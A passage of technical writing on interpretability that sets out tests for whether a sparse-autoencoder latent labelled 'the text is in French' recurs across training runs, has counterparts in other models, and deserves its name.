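Even then, the name may be incomplete. Suppose the French unit has a value of 0.8 for news and 0.9 for novels. Both count as French if the threshold is 0.5, but later layers could use the difference to recognise novels. Raising the value from 0.8 to 0.9 would then change the apparent kind of text from news to novel, but not its language. Rounding the value to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but would again discard information.

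An imposed feature, like the customer_age variable a programmer put in the shop's software, can be just as useful as a discovered one. But networks designed with imposed features show only that people can build in named, discrete features, not that ordinary training produces them.

### Testing a feature for French text

Suppose an SAE trained on an ordinary language model has a latent labelled "the text is in French". To test whether this latent reappears, we can train more SAEs with different random initializations, dictionary sizes and collections of text. Some collections should contain French news and others French novels, so that we don't mistake a latent for one kind of writing for a latent for French. If individual latents vary but the same small subspace appears each time, the claim of stability should be about the subspace.

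We should look for a feature's counterpart in a second model without using a shared dictionary. One way is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on that model, match latents by which texts activate them, and check the match on new texts. As a control, we can do the same with arbitrary groups of unrelated texts.

Next, we can lower the latent's value while the model continues a French letter. The model should switch languages, but its knowledge of geography and its ability to add should stay the same. Testing other languages is important, because a change that also disrupts Spanish may affect Romance languages or foreign text in general.

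The name needs its own test, with texts chosen so that rival names make different predictions. Each answer in this table is for the last token of the text:

| Text | "The text is in French" | "The topic is France" | "The next word will be French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a recipe from Quebec, in French | active | inactive | active |
| an English history of Paris | inactive | active | inactive |
| "The French word for dog is" | inactive | inactive | active |
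| a letter from Quebec in French, followed by "In English:" | active | inactive | inactive |

Ordinary French articles about France would activate all three, so a thousand of them wouldn't help us choose.

Finally, we should repeat the tests on a network with random weights. As with SAEs trained on random networks, a simple readout might succeed there just because French texts share many words. A better test fits the readout on one set of French and English texts, then evaluates it on another set that shares no tokens with the first. In a random network, nothing links the new French words to the earlier ones, so the readout should do no better than chance.

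| Test | What passing would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| recurrence across seeds, sizes and texts | the latent is not an accident of one SAE | whether the model uses it |
| counterpart in a second model | both models make the same distinction | whether they use it in the same way |
| selective effect when changed | someone can control the language of the output, at least for similar prompts | whether other directions would work equally well |
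| correct predictions for unseen cases | the name is better than the rivals tested | whether a rival nobody considered is better still |
| failure on a random network | training produced what the test detects | whether the name is right |

A latent can fail one of these tests and still pass others. A latent with no counterpart in the second model could still be a discrete feature of the first if it recurs and has a selective effect. The "coff" latent might fail only the test of its name, in which case renaming it would correct the error.
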